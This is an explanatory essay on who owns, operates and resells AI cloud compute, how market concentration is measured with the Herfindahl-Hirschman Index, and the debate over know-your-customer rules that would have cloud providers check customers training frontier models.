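# Who controls AI compute: measuring concentration when cloud capacity is resold

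## How AI computing power is owned, rented and resold

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, mainly graphics processors (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Data-centre companies install these chips by the tens of thousands, wire them together and rent out time on them. Even the best-known AI developers normally rent. The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI Chip Owners*, its public dataset on who holds the world's AI chips, that the vast majority of the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to other companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

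The biggest holders of AI chips are the hyperscalers, the very large data-centre companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, hold fewer chips and are newer companies whose main business is renting them out. Resellers sell access to compute that another company owns and runs. Buyers will find dozens of sellers with different prices and software, and may reasonably conclude that AI compute is a crowded market.

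Several sellers may be offering the same company's chips. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, rents GPUs to customers under its own name and rents a large block of them to Microsoft. Cloudflare, a company best known for speeding up and protecting websites, lists Nebius as a supplier for Workers AI, its service for running AI models (Cloudflare, 2025). Counting sellers would give three separate sources (Nebius, Microsoft and Cloudflare), while counting owners would attribute to Nebius a block of chips whose use Microsoft now directs.

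Competition authorities need to know who owns, rents and resells AI computing power before they can judge whether too few companies hold an input that every AI developer needs. Governments that want to know who is training powerful models need the same information to decide which company to ask.

### The roles around a single chip

The maker of an AI chip is the company that designs and sells it, usually Nvidia, although the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does the physical fabrication and several hyperscalers design their own chips. The owner is whoever bought the chip, but ownership is often complicated. Epoch AI points out that outside investors may hold part of a data centre through a joint venture, and that a company may pledge a whole cluster as collateral for a loan. The group therefore assigns owners informally and advises against reading its figures as a statement of anyone's assets.

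The operator keeps the chips powered, cooled and connected, and has administrator access, so it can shut a customer out. The landlord owns the building but doesn't have to own anything inside it. For example, Nebius has been installing GPUs in a Paris facility of Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius Inks $17.4B Deal with Microsoft for AI Infrastructure*. The tenant has the right to use a block of chips under a rental contract. If there is a reseller, it rents capacity from the operator and resells it in smaller amounts. The end user is whoever wants the result, such as a biotech company running a simulation or a person typing a question into ChatGPT.

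One company can fill nearly all of these roles. Google designs a chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), owns the units it keeps, operates them, and divides their time between its own laboratory Google DeepMind, its other products and outside customers. When a different company fills each role, it is unclear who controls the chip. A useful concept in these cases is effective control, the practical power to decide who uses a block of chips, or to cut that use off, whoever owns them. Different companies can hold these two powers at the same time, since a tenant with a long exclusive contract can decide who uses the chips while the operator can nearly always cut that tenant off.

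Infrastructure as a service, the standard form of rental, splits control in this way. The customer rents raw computing capacity (processors, storage and networking) with no finished application on top. Under the definition that US federal agencies use, from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the customer can install any software, including the operating system, but "does not manage or control the underlying cloud infrastructure". The provider meters the service and can monitor and limit each customer's use. It therefore knows the size and timing of a job and can end it, while the customer decides what the job is. Mell and Grance define platform as a service separately, as an arrangement in which the customer supplies only its application and the provider runs everything beneath it. The distinction has some legal significance because the US Commerce Department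 built its 2024 proposal for customer checks around infrastructure as a service, and many AI resellers sell something closer to a platform.

### Three arrangements in use today

Modal Labs, an American start-up, resells computing power from a hyperscaler. Its customers write a program, state what kind of GPU it needs, and pay by the second while it runs. The GPUs belong to other companies. Modal's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the part of its contract that covers personal data, states that the company "does not operate physical servers or other infrastructure". Oracle's *Modal Labs solves AI compute snags for developers with OCI AI Infrastructure* (September 2024) announced that Modal was running on Oracle's cloud, using Nvidia's H100, A100 and A10 chips.

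Oracle is now one of Modal's many suppliers. Modal's *Cloud infrastructure designed for AI workloads* advertises a scheduler that places work "across 20+ clouds and 100+ regions". Customers can choose little beyond geography. *Region selection*, a page of Modal's technical documentation, lists places such as the western United States or Japan, at a surcharge of 15% for a broad region and 75% for a narrow one, but no cloud companies. Modal publishes the names of its suppliers in the addendum, but a customer that objects to a new supplier has no remedy except to cancel its subscription.

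Modal is more than a middleman, because its customers pay for its scheduling software, but it adds a seller to the market without adding any compute. A reseller's suppliers can also change quickly, so a list of them can soon be incomplete. Baseten, another company that runs AI models on rented hardware, lists Amazon and Google Cloud as compute providers in its *Trust Center*. On 20 October 2026 it announced that it was adding a supplier named Datasection, and on 6 November another named Buzz HPC.

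A neocloud that owns its chips looks more straightforward. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity on Epoch AI's figures, so it probably owned more compute than Elon Musk's AI company xAI at the end of 2025, but less than any hyperscaler. Quite a few neoclouds began as cryptocurrency miners, as Curry reports in *AI Demand Pushes Neoclouds into the Channel Conversation* (2026), and so already knew how to buy electricity and cool densely packed chips. Neoclouds can charge less than half a hyperscaler's hourly price for comparable capacity.

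A cloud company such as CoreWeave can own, operate and sell computing capacity itself, sometimes directly to an AI developer. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) names CoreWeave as a supplier of cloud infrastructure in five countries, alongside Microsoft, Oracle, Google, Amazon and the chip maker Cerebras. CoreWeave is still tied to its chip supplier, Nvidia, which has invested in it and agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity it fails to sell, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study for competition authorities.

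AI developers can also become suppliers of the same kind. Curry notes that Anthropic has taken all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI built for its own models. The deal would not have altered a list of the companies that own AI chips, although it would have considerably changed a list of those that use them.

Counts of computing power are most likely to go wrong when a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud. Nebius (2025) announced in September that it would supply Microsoft with dedicated capacity from a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. The five-year contract is worth about $17.4 billion, or $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes additional services. The annual report that Nebius filed in April 2026 shows that Microsoft owes up to the full $17.4 billion whether or not it uses the chips, and has committed to pay nearly $7 billion of it upfront (The Energy Mag, *Microsoft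 Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal*, 2026). Nebius planned to pay for the equipment with income from the contract and debt secured against it.

Nebius owns the chips, but Microsoft is largely financing them and can use them for five years. Epoch AI attributes rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, so it would count these chips under Nebius. That rule is sensible for a dataset about owners, but it makes some compute that a hyperscaler directs appear to lie outside the hyperscalers.

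Epoch AI observes that Microsoft rents out some of the capacity it rents from neoclouds, and its customers may be resellers too. Google became a customer of CoreWeave in 2025, reportedly as part of Google's own deal to supply OpenAI. If the report is right, CoreWeave owns chips that Google rents and OpenAI uses. OpenAI also lists CoreWeave as a direct supplier, so a list of OpenAI's suppliers would then include CoreWeave's chips under both Google's name and CoreWeave's.

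### Measuring compute and its concentration

Any count of this kind needs a unit, because AI chips differ widely in speed. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which converts each chip into a number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of the H100)

Peak speed here means how many 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, or 16-bit operations if it cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit does not account for memory, networking or how busy the chips are. Epoch AI's totals can also include chips that are not yet running, because it mostly infers the totals from the revenue that chip vendors record on delivery, and a delivered chip can take weeks or months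 to start running in a data centre.

With shares in hand, the usual measure of concentration in competition law is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one firm has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms has an HHI close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% contributes 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each contribute 400 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives a figure that is easier to picture, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces this interpretation to the economist Morris Adelman in 1969. A cruder measure, the three-firm concentration ratio, adds the shares of the three largest firms, regardless of how the total is split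 among them.

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, sell all the AI compute in a market, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. This is as concentrated as a market of 3.3 equal firms, and the three largest firms have 90% of sales. If C and D resell A's capacity, A owns 70% of the compute, and the HHI nearly doubles when calculated by ownership of the chips. If instead A rents half of what it sells from two neoclouds in equal amounts, the HHI by ownership is a third lower than the HHI by sales.

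| | By seller | By owner, if C and D resell A's chips | By owner, if A rents half its chips from E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| F | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| HHI | 3,000 | 5,800 | 2,000 |
| Equal-firm equivalent | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Three-firm ratio | 90% | 100% | 70% |

Both kinds of deal are common, so we can't know in advance whether the correction will raise or lower the figure. Counting chips by owner is also not obviously the right method. If A has E's and F's chips under exclusive contract for five years, the original figure of 3,000 arguably better reflects who can turn a customer away. The result depends mainly on which company each chip is attributed to.

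The merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 classify a market with an HHI above 1,800 as "highly concentrated" (Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*). A merger that leaves a market above that threshold and raises the index by more than 100 points is presumed illegal, though the companies may rebut the presumption. The increase equals twice the product of the two companies' shares, so a merger of C and D in the seller's column would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points. The 2010 guidelines had set the thresholds higher, at an HHI of 2,500 and an increase of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The agencies first used 1,800 in 1982 and returned to it in 2023. The FTC was still relying on the 2023 guidelines for AI mergers in January 2026, as Brown reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026).

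The 2010 threshold for a highly concentrated market corresponds to four equal-sized firms, and the current threshold to between five and six. A market with four firms always scores at least 2,500, even if their shares are equal. If five hyperscalers each held a fifth of all AI compute, the market would score 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated now but would not have in 2015.

Actual markets have many smaller firms, and published data rarely give their individual shares. Akimitsu includes these unnamed firms in the market total but omits their squared shares from the HHI, so his figure is a lower bound. For cloud infrastructure in 2025, he reports a three-firm ratio of 63% and an HHI of 1,410, which is equivalent to about seven equal-sized firms and well under the threshold. He calculates the HHI from revenue shares, which he labels a proxy for installed computing capacity. Revenue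 is credited to the firm that bills the customer, even if another firm owns the hardware.

The guidelines exist to screen mergers, and a high index is not an offence in itself. Competition lawyers treat a score of 3,000 as a warning about prices and exclusion. The same score is fairly convenient for oversight, because an official who wants to know who is training large models can get the answer from a handful of companies.

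### Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to verify who its customer is, keep records and sometimes report to the authorities. The model comes from banking. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 led to formal identity checks on people opening accounts. A further rule, in force from 2018, required banks to identify the people who own or control a corporate customer, because a bank can verify a company's name without knowing whose money it is handling.

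KYC rules for compute have the same weakness, as the arrangements above show. If the duty fell on owners, Nebius would have to verify that its customer at Vineland is Microsoft, which is already well known. If it fell only on hyperscalers, it would reach the customers to whom Microsoft rents those chips. But Oracle's check would identify Modal, not Modal's customers, and a developer renting directly from CoreWeave would not be covered. A duty on every seller would close both gaps on paper, but it would require supervising a large and changing set of companies, some of which own no hardware. The reach of a KYC rule therefore depends on whether the company that must check its customers also has effective control of the chips.

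Some people think governments can oversee the most consequential AI development through a few large cloud companies, because those companies control enough of the world's compute. Others reply that there are already too many providers for this to work, and that a customer who wants to avoid scrutiny can turn to a reseller or use compute outside the five hyperscalers. A third camp thinks the real control lies with the chip makers, financiers and states that decide who gets chips, rather than with cloud providers.

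## The case for overseeing AI through a few large cloud companies

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. A government that wants to know who is building the most capable models could try to track any of these, but compute is by far the easiest. Because most developers rent their compute, the government could track it through the large cloud companies. In papers from 2023 and 2024, a small group of researchers, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), developed the case for making those companies check their customers. They were concerned that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

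### Why compute is the easiest input to follow

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues base their case on compute being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and on its concentrated supply chain.

AI compute is detectable because a frontier model needs thousands of chips working together, which use a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields, and they need permits and a large grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. A satellite photograph can show such a building but not what its computers are doing, so a government would still have to ask its operator.

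Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Once someone has published an algorithm, however, anyone can copy it for free and nobody can recall it, as the US government found when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips, look up their speed and express the total in H100-equivalents. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts, for example, tend to favour older researchers and some fields over others.

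The supply chain is concentrated because TSMC makes the large majority of advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues were writing. They count cloud services as concentrated too, but concentration supports oversight through cloud companies less well than the other three properties do, because the near-monopolies are in making chips rather than renting them out. They also describe control over computation in general as "fairly widely distributed", with large data centres as an exception.

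Another argument is that AI is easier to oversee during training than afterwards. A training run is a single large event that someone has to host. Once the model is trained, a copy can run on relatively few chips, and the developer may publish it or thieves may steal it, after which finding every copy is hopeless. Sastry and colleagues accept that this advantage erodes, because better algorithms and chips make any given level of capability cheaper to reach each year. But they argue that the most capable models will still need the most compute for as long as adding compute improves results. If so, overseeing compute gives governments early notice of new capabilities, but it can't stop existing ones from spreading.

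### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States adapt the checks that banks carry out on their customers. Their scheme would cover any company that gives others access to large amounts of computing power, mostly cloud companies. They left open whether it should also cover companies that train models on their own chips. In practice, they expected it to affect a small number of customers at a small number of American providers, giving Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples of such providers.

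The duty would begin at a threshold, which Egan and Heim define as a total number of arithmetic operations. They suggested starting at roughly the amount that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its leading model at the time, and reviewing the figure regularly. Later that year, in a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order on AI had just adopted that number, and it was above the training compute of every existing model. A provider can estimate how close a customer is from its bill:

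operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. On Heim and Egan's figures, a customer that wanted to reach 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would need about 48,000 of them running at 40% of their peak:

48,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 10²⁶

At $5 per chip per hour, this would cost about $350 million. Orders of that size go through a sales team and often require the provider to build a cluster, so the provider will know about them well in advance. For customers whose use grows more gradually, Egan and Heim recommend warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use tiny amounts of compute and a handful use enormous amounts.

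The provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors, and check them against government registries. It would also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. The customer would describe in general terms what it wanted the compute for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. The provider would then watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it would run a finished model.

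The provider would keep most of this information and report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. Such a customer might be on a sanctions list or the Entity List (the Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign organisations), have strong ties to a country of concern, or be unable to explain where its money came from. A customer that requested much more compute than anyone had yet used to train a model could also fit the profile.

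A new unit in the Commerce Department would run and update the scheme and receive the reports, which would help it identify who is training large models. Egan and Heim wanted the department to require a licence for supplying above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List, and to have the power to order providers to pause or stop supplying customers that broke the rules. If Congress later required developers to meet safety or cybersecurity standards, providers could ask customers to confirm that they met them before supplying the compute.

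Egan and Heim draw on the history of banking to recommend substantial fines, spot checks and possibly rewards for whistleblowers. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

### What a provider can tell without reading the customer's data

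*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond identity checks and proposes four roles for compute providers. As a securer, the provider protects a customer's model from theft. As a record keeper, it retains information about who used how much compute, which investigators could consult after an accident. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are who they say they are and are doing what they said they would. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer's access.

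The roles can work together. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before training a model above the threshold. The provider could ask for proof of notification before giving a developer access to the chips, compare the developer's actual use with the use it described, and suspend the account if the two didn't match. Airlines do something similar when they keep passenger records, check passports and deny boarding.

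Heim and colleagues looked at the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them to find out what data they collect. Providers already collect most of the data the scheme needs, because they use it for billing and maintenance.

| Data | Does the provider already have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login locations | Yes | Who the customer appears to be |
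| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | The largest job the customer could have run |
| Electricity use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the job looks like training |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | Which model it is and what it learned from |

The size of a job is easier to establish. A provider can calculate an upper limit from rental records, since a customer can't perform more operations than its rented chips can handle during the rental. The customer may have run ten small jobs instead of one large one, but if the limit is below the threshold, the provider doesn't need to investigate further.

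The provider can look at how the chips communicate to tell what type of job a customer is running. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips exchange results in regular patterns and send little data outside the cluster. A cluster that is serving a finished model to the public sends a constant stream of short answers to many different addresses, and it is usually less busy at night. The provider can observe all of this without opening the customer's files.

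How well this works on real frontier systems is uncertain. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy in a set of more than 3,000 jobs recorded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But in most studies of this kind, the researchers had run the jobs themselves, on only a few types of equipment. Heim and colleagues also think a 5% error rate might be too high. At that rate, a provider that screened 1,000 jobs would misjudge 50, and each mistake could send an innocent customer's name to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest using the software only to decide which customers to question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of such methods, also finds that providers' existing data covers the core indicators, but adds that nobody has systematically tested classification on customers who are trying to disguise their work.

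Providers currently can't tell from metadata which model a customer is running or whether it passed a safety test. Confidential computing may eventually help. The chip seals off a job so that even the provider can't look inside, and issues a proof of some chosen fact about it. Heim and colleagues describe this as promising but unproven for large training runs.

Heim and colleagues also acknowledge a conflict of interest. Their scheme treats the cloud company as an independent check on the developer, but Google is both a cloud company and a developer, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in developers that rent from them. In these cases, both the cloud company and the developer gain from rapid progress and have a reason to under-report. Heim and colleagues suggest addressing this with outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly limits on the partnerships themselves.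 The conflict is a serious problem for this approach because the companies with the most compute to oversee are often the least independent of the developers who use it.

### Why rented compute is easier to govern than exported chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In their submission to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan argue that renting out chips gives a government much finer control than selling them. An exporter can refuse to ship chips to a particular country, but after shipping them it has little say over who receives them next or how they are used. A buyer can also combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

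A cloud company can see how much computing power each customer uses, check the customer's identity again at any time, and end the service if circumstances change. The government can therefore allow a foreign company to rent modest amounts of compute and step in only if its use approaches the threshold.

For this reason Heim and Egan opposed a complete ban on renting compute to Chinese customers. They thought a ban would push customers towards less regulated countries, encourage China to build its own industry, and leave the United States unable to see what those customers were doing. Instead they proposed that cloud companies report every six months how much compute they supplied to each region, including to customers below the threshold. A sudden rise might show that someone was dividing up a large project, and the government could then tighten the rules.

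The argument is persuasive as a comparison between two ways of supplying the same customer. But it assumes that the provider is willing to cut the customer off and that the customer can't easily switch to another provider.

### Proposals since 2025

Later proposals go further than the original one by Egan and Heim. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body require large providers to verify every user above a compute threshold and refuse anyone they can't verify. Inspectors would examine the providers' customer records and usage logs. Egan and Heim also wanted international cooperation, similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, but they started with American law and a scheme mostly for gathering information.

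The discussion in Washington has turned towards export controls. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a 2026 brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports a bill that would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access to controlled chips. The department has said in advisory opinions since 2009 that its export powers do not cover cloud services. The brief cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase the advanced compute available to China by about 60%.

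IAPS considers the Senate's version of the bill too narrow because it covers only infrastructure as a service. A customer could still train a model on a managed platform, so IAPS wants the bill to include platforms too. The version the House passed appears to go further and cover finished software, which could give the department power over access to AI models themselves.

Two other works are more cautious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers, so they do not show compute that a developer owns or the combined total for a customer who uses several providers. *Beyond Training* (2026), which concerns the oversight of models in use, concludes that governing through intermediaries is "necessary but insufficient". It cites the argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have made the approach partly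 obsolete, because the people running them do not depend on a few cloud companies. This is a strong objection to using the cloud to control how people use AI, but a weaker one to the original purpose of finding out who is training the next frontier model.

### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Cloud customers expect their provider not to look at their work, and Sastry and colleagues accept that reports on compute use could expose personal information and trade secrets. Supporters reply that the checks use billing data the provider already holds and affect only a few companies with very large projects. Heim and colleagues add that data-protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on information about companies. Under their proposal, a provider could keep its records to itself unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect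 a violation.

This addresses concerns about personal privacy fairly well, but it is weaker on commercial secrecy. AI companies increasingly refuse to say how much compute they used to train a model, and a provider would be calculating that figure. If it leaked, competitors would learn roughly how much it would cost them to catch up.

Foreign customers have more to worry about, because the information would go to another country's government. A US proposal of January 2024 would have required cloud companies to report the expected size and dates of a foreign customer's training run, along with details of the customer's cybersecurity (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). A group of French experts warned President Macron that the American plans raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could strengthen US dominance in AI.

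Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would only confirm that the developer had given notice. Heim and colleagues suggest that, for close allies, the cloud provider report to the government of the country where the customer is based. Either arrangement would remove much of the objection, but only in countries that agreed to take part.

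The reply also applies mainly to training. What people type into a finished model can be highly personal, and *Beyond Training* points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) expresses doubt that providers could legally or commercially monitor use on the necessary scale, and notes that critics have called even customer checks incompatible with privacy rules. Egan and Heim's scheme excludes the running of finished models. This keeps the scheme modest but leaves out a great deal, because most AI compute was already used to run models rather than train them when Sastry and colleagues were writing.

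### Compliance costs and the largest firms

Banks spend heavily on checking their customers. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of $56.7 billion for financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada in 2022. The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan* described opposition to customer checks in the cloud from executives at Amazon and other technology companies in 2023, though Microsoft had called for customer checks on advanced AI.

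Heim and Egan reply that bank rules cover every customer and every transaction over $10,000, while a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would affect only companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. A few identity checks would cost little by comparison. The reply is convincing for their own scheme, but not for broader ones. The 2024 US proposal would have required providers to identify all their foreign customers, whatever they used the cloud for. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's note to clients by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, called the proposal potentially burdensome and pointed out that it extended to services such as content delivery networks, which speed up websites and have little to do with training AI.

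A fixed threshold also covers more customers as models grow. Heim and Egan expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which would increase it 8 to 64 times in three years. A threshold that was above every existing model in 2023 would therefore soon cover much ordinary commercial work. Raising the threshold would keep costs down, but the government would then no longer track models it had once thought worth checking.

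Oversight rules could weaken competition because a hyperscaler can spread the cost of a compliance department over far more customers than a small provider can. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that new duties could keep smaller companies out of the market and increase the hyperscalers' power. They recommend common standards and freely available tools, and expect the effect to be small because the rules would apply only to providers capable of hosting very large projects. Their expectation seems reasonable for a neocloud with a handful of big tenants, which would have few identities to check. The risk to a small provider would be greater if a rule had no threshold, or if customers assumed that a hyperscaler was the safer choice.

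### The premise that the covered firms hold enough compute

This case depends on the covered companies holding enough of the world's AI compute that a developer can't do without them. The early papers gave reasons to believe this but did not measure it. Egan and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had the capacity for a large training run, and that American technology companies owned most of them. They added that only a minority contained AI chips and that nobody knew the exact number. Figures for the whole cloud market, such as the two-thirds share that Allison and Triolo gave for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, include storage and ordinary websites. According to Epoch AI's more recent ownership data, the five hyperscalers own about 71% of AI compute.

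Whether 71% is enough depends partly on whether a developer can stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several providers. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be very difficult for a frontier model. Each new generation has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is set just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few providers could supply that much compute, and training across so many sites would be slow and expensive. The argument is weaker for a model that only slightly exceeds the threshold, since two or three providers might be enough.

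The argument also depends on which companies have the duty. If only the five hyperscalers have it, the argument holds only if no developer can find around 48,000 H100s for two months anywhere else. Egan and Heim's definition is broad enough to include neoclouds with that much capacity, but the government would then have more companies to supervise, and the idea was attractive because there were only a handful.

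## The case that too many providers exist for that to work

A buyer of AI compute can now choose from more than a hundred sellers. Some competition economists take this to mean that the market is working and that governments should mostly leave it alone. Trade associations and some security specialists conclude that a customer turned away by one provider will go to another. The economists' argument holds only if the sellers really compete with one another, while the security argument holds if even one other seller has enough chips and asks few questions.

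### The argument that compute is a competitive market

*Compute for Gen AI* (2025), by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, makes the economic argument at length. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, commissioned the study and chose its question, though the consultancy describes the findings as its own. Amazon would be an obvious target of any intervention in this market.

Copenhagen Economics looked for signs of a competitive market rather than calculating an HHI. It found all the signs it looked for, including new firms entering, buyers using several suppliers, and falling prices, and concluded that regulation "may be premature".

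The count of more than 100 providers comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Copenhagen Economics adds 48 companies that sell servers with Nvidia chips for customers to run themselves. It acknowledges that it can't tell whether buyers would accept all the cloud providers as substitutes. This is a large gap, because a company that rents out a few hundred GPUs can't replace Microsoft for a developer that needs 50,000.

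The study cites a Google Cloud survey in which 93% of organisations used more than one source of compute for generative AI. That figure includes the 33% that combined their own servers with a single public cloud. Only 60% used two or more cloud companies, which is still a majority but weaker evidence that customers can easily leave one cloud for another.

Newer companies are also growing quickly. CoreWeave's revenue grew by an estimated 330% from 2023 to 2024, compared with 19% for Amazon Web Services, although Amazon started from a far larger base.

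Prices have fallen sharply. The cost of renting an H100 fell from a peak of $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. At one large cloud company, which Copenhagen Economics does not name, the price of a fixed amount of computation fell by about 74% between 2019 and 2025, after inflation. But better chips would lower that price even in a market with little competition, and Copenhagen Economics accepts that the available data can't separate the effect of better chips from that of competition. Its research also ended in June 2025.

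One estimate in the study weakens this case. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 75% of the overall public cloud market, but they may account for nearly 96% of new public cloud AI projects. If three firms split 96% of a market equally, its HHI would be at least 3 × 32² = 3,072, and an unequal split would make it higher. The estimate counts projects regardless of size, so it is a poor guide to shares of compute, but it does show that a market can have a hundred sellers and an HHI far above the American threshold of 1,800.

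Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, read much of the same evidence more cautiously. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, with support from Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators. Meyers and Bourreau think market shares show a concentrated sector that may be becoming more concentrated, which they call a potential concern. They are more optimistic about investment and innovation, which suggest that smaller firms have room to grow, but they call many of the threats to the largest companies "nascent".

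They also list which of five cloud companies each of 13 AI developers used. Eight of the developers used more than one, which should give them some bargaining power. But 11 of the 13 used Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so most of those with more than one supplier still used one of the big three.

Meyers and Bourreau's most useful distinction is between training a model and running one. Some smaller cloud companies can help a developer adapt or run a finished model but can't afford the equipment to train a large one. As developers use more of their compute to run models, these companies can compete for more of the business, but developers don't necessarily gain more places to train. The evidence that the market is competitive is therefore fairly good for ordinary AI work and much weaker for the very large training runs that Egan and Heim wanted to oversee.

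### The argument that refused customers will go elsewhere

Critics of customer checks often predict displacement, where a rule moves the activity it targets to another provider without reducing it. Many made this argument in 2024 in response to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the US proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs.

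The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, gave one of the clearest statements of this case. It quoted a 2023 report in which the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives, thought identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American infrastructure, partly because attackers could move to "non-cooperative" providers abroad. The coalition added that an American provider can at least watch for abuse and stop it, but loses that power if the customer leaves.

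The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, predicted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that some honest foreign customers would choose a non-American cloud because they didn't want the US government to know about their work. It thought dishonest customers might well stay and lie about who they were, or keep their projects just below the reporting threshold.

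The US-China Business Council also doubted that the checks would catch anyone determined, because malicious customers can supply valid company details (USCBC, 2024). SIIA, a software industry association, warned of evasion and of higher costs for small firms. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from several trade associations, argued that reports on large AI models would undermine honest customers' trust in American providers.

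Losing honest customers would also weaken oversight, because the companies that carry out checks would hold a smaller share of the market and their foreign competitors would have more money to buy chips. Allison and Triolo noted in 2024 that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu were already competing with American clouds in some countries, especially poorer ones. They also thought a rule made by Washington alone could encourage European governments to favour their own providers.

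Most of the organisations making this case represent companies that would have had to pay for the checks. They may still be right, but their evidence is weak. The coalition quotes the advisory committee's admission that it "was not briefed on any rigorous studies" of the trade-offs. The committee's members relied on their knowledge of the industry, and nobody had measured how many customers would move.

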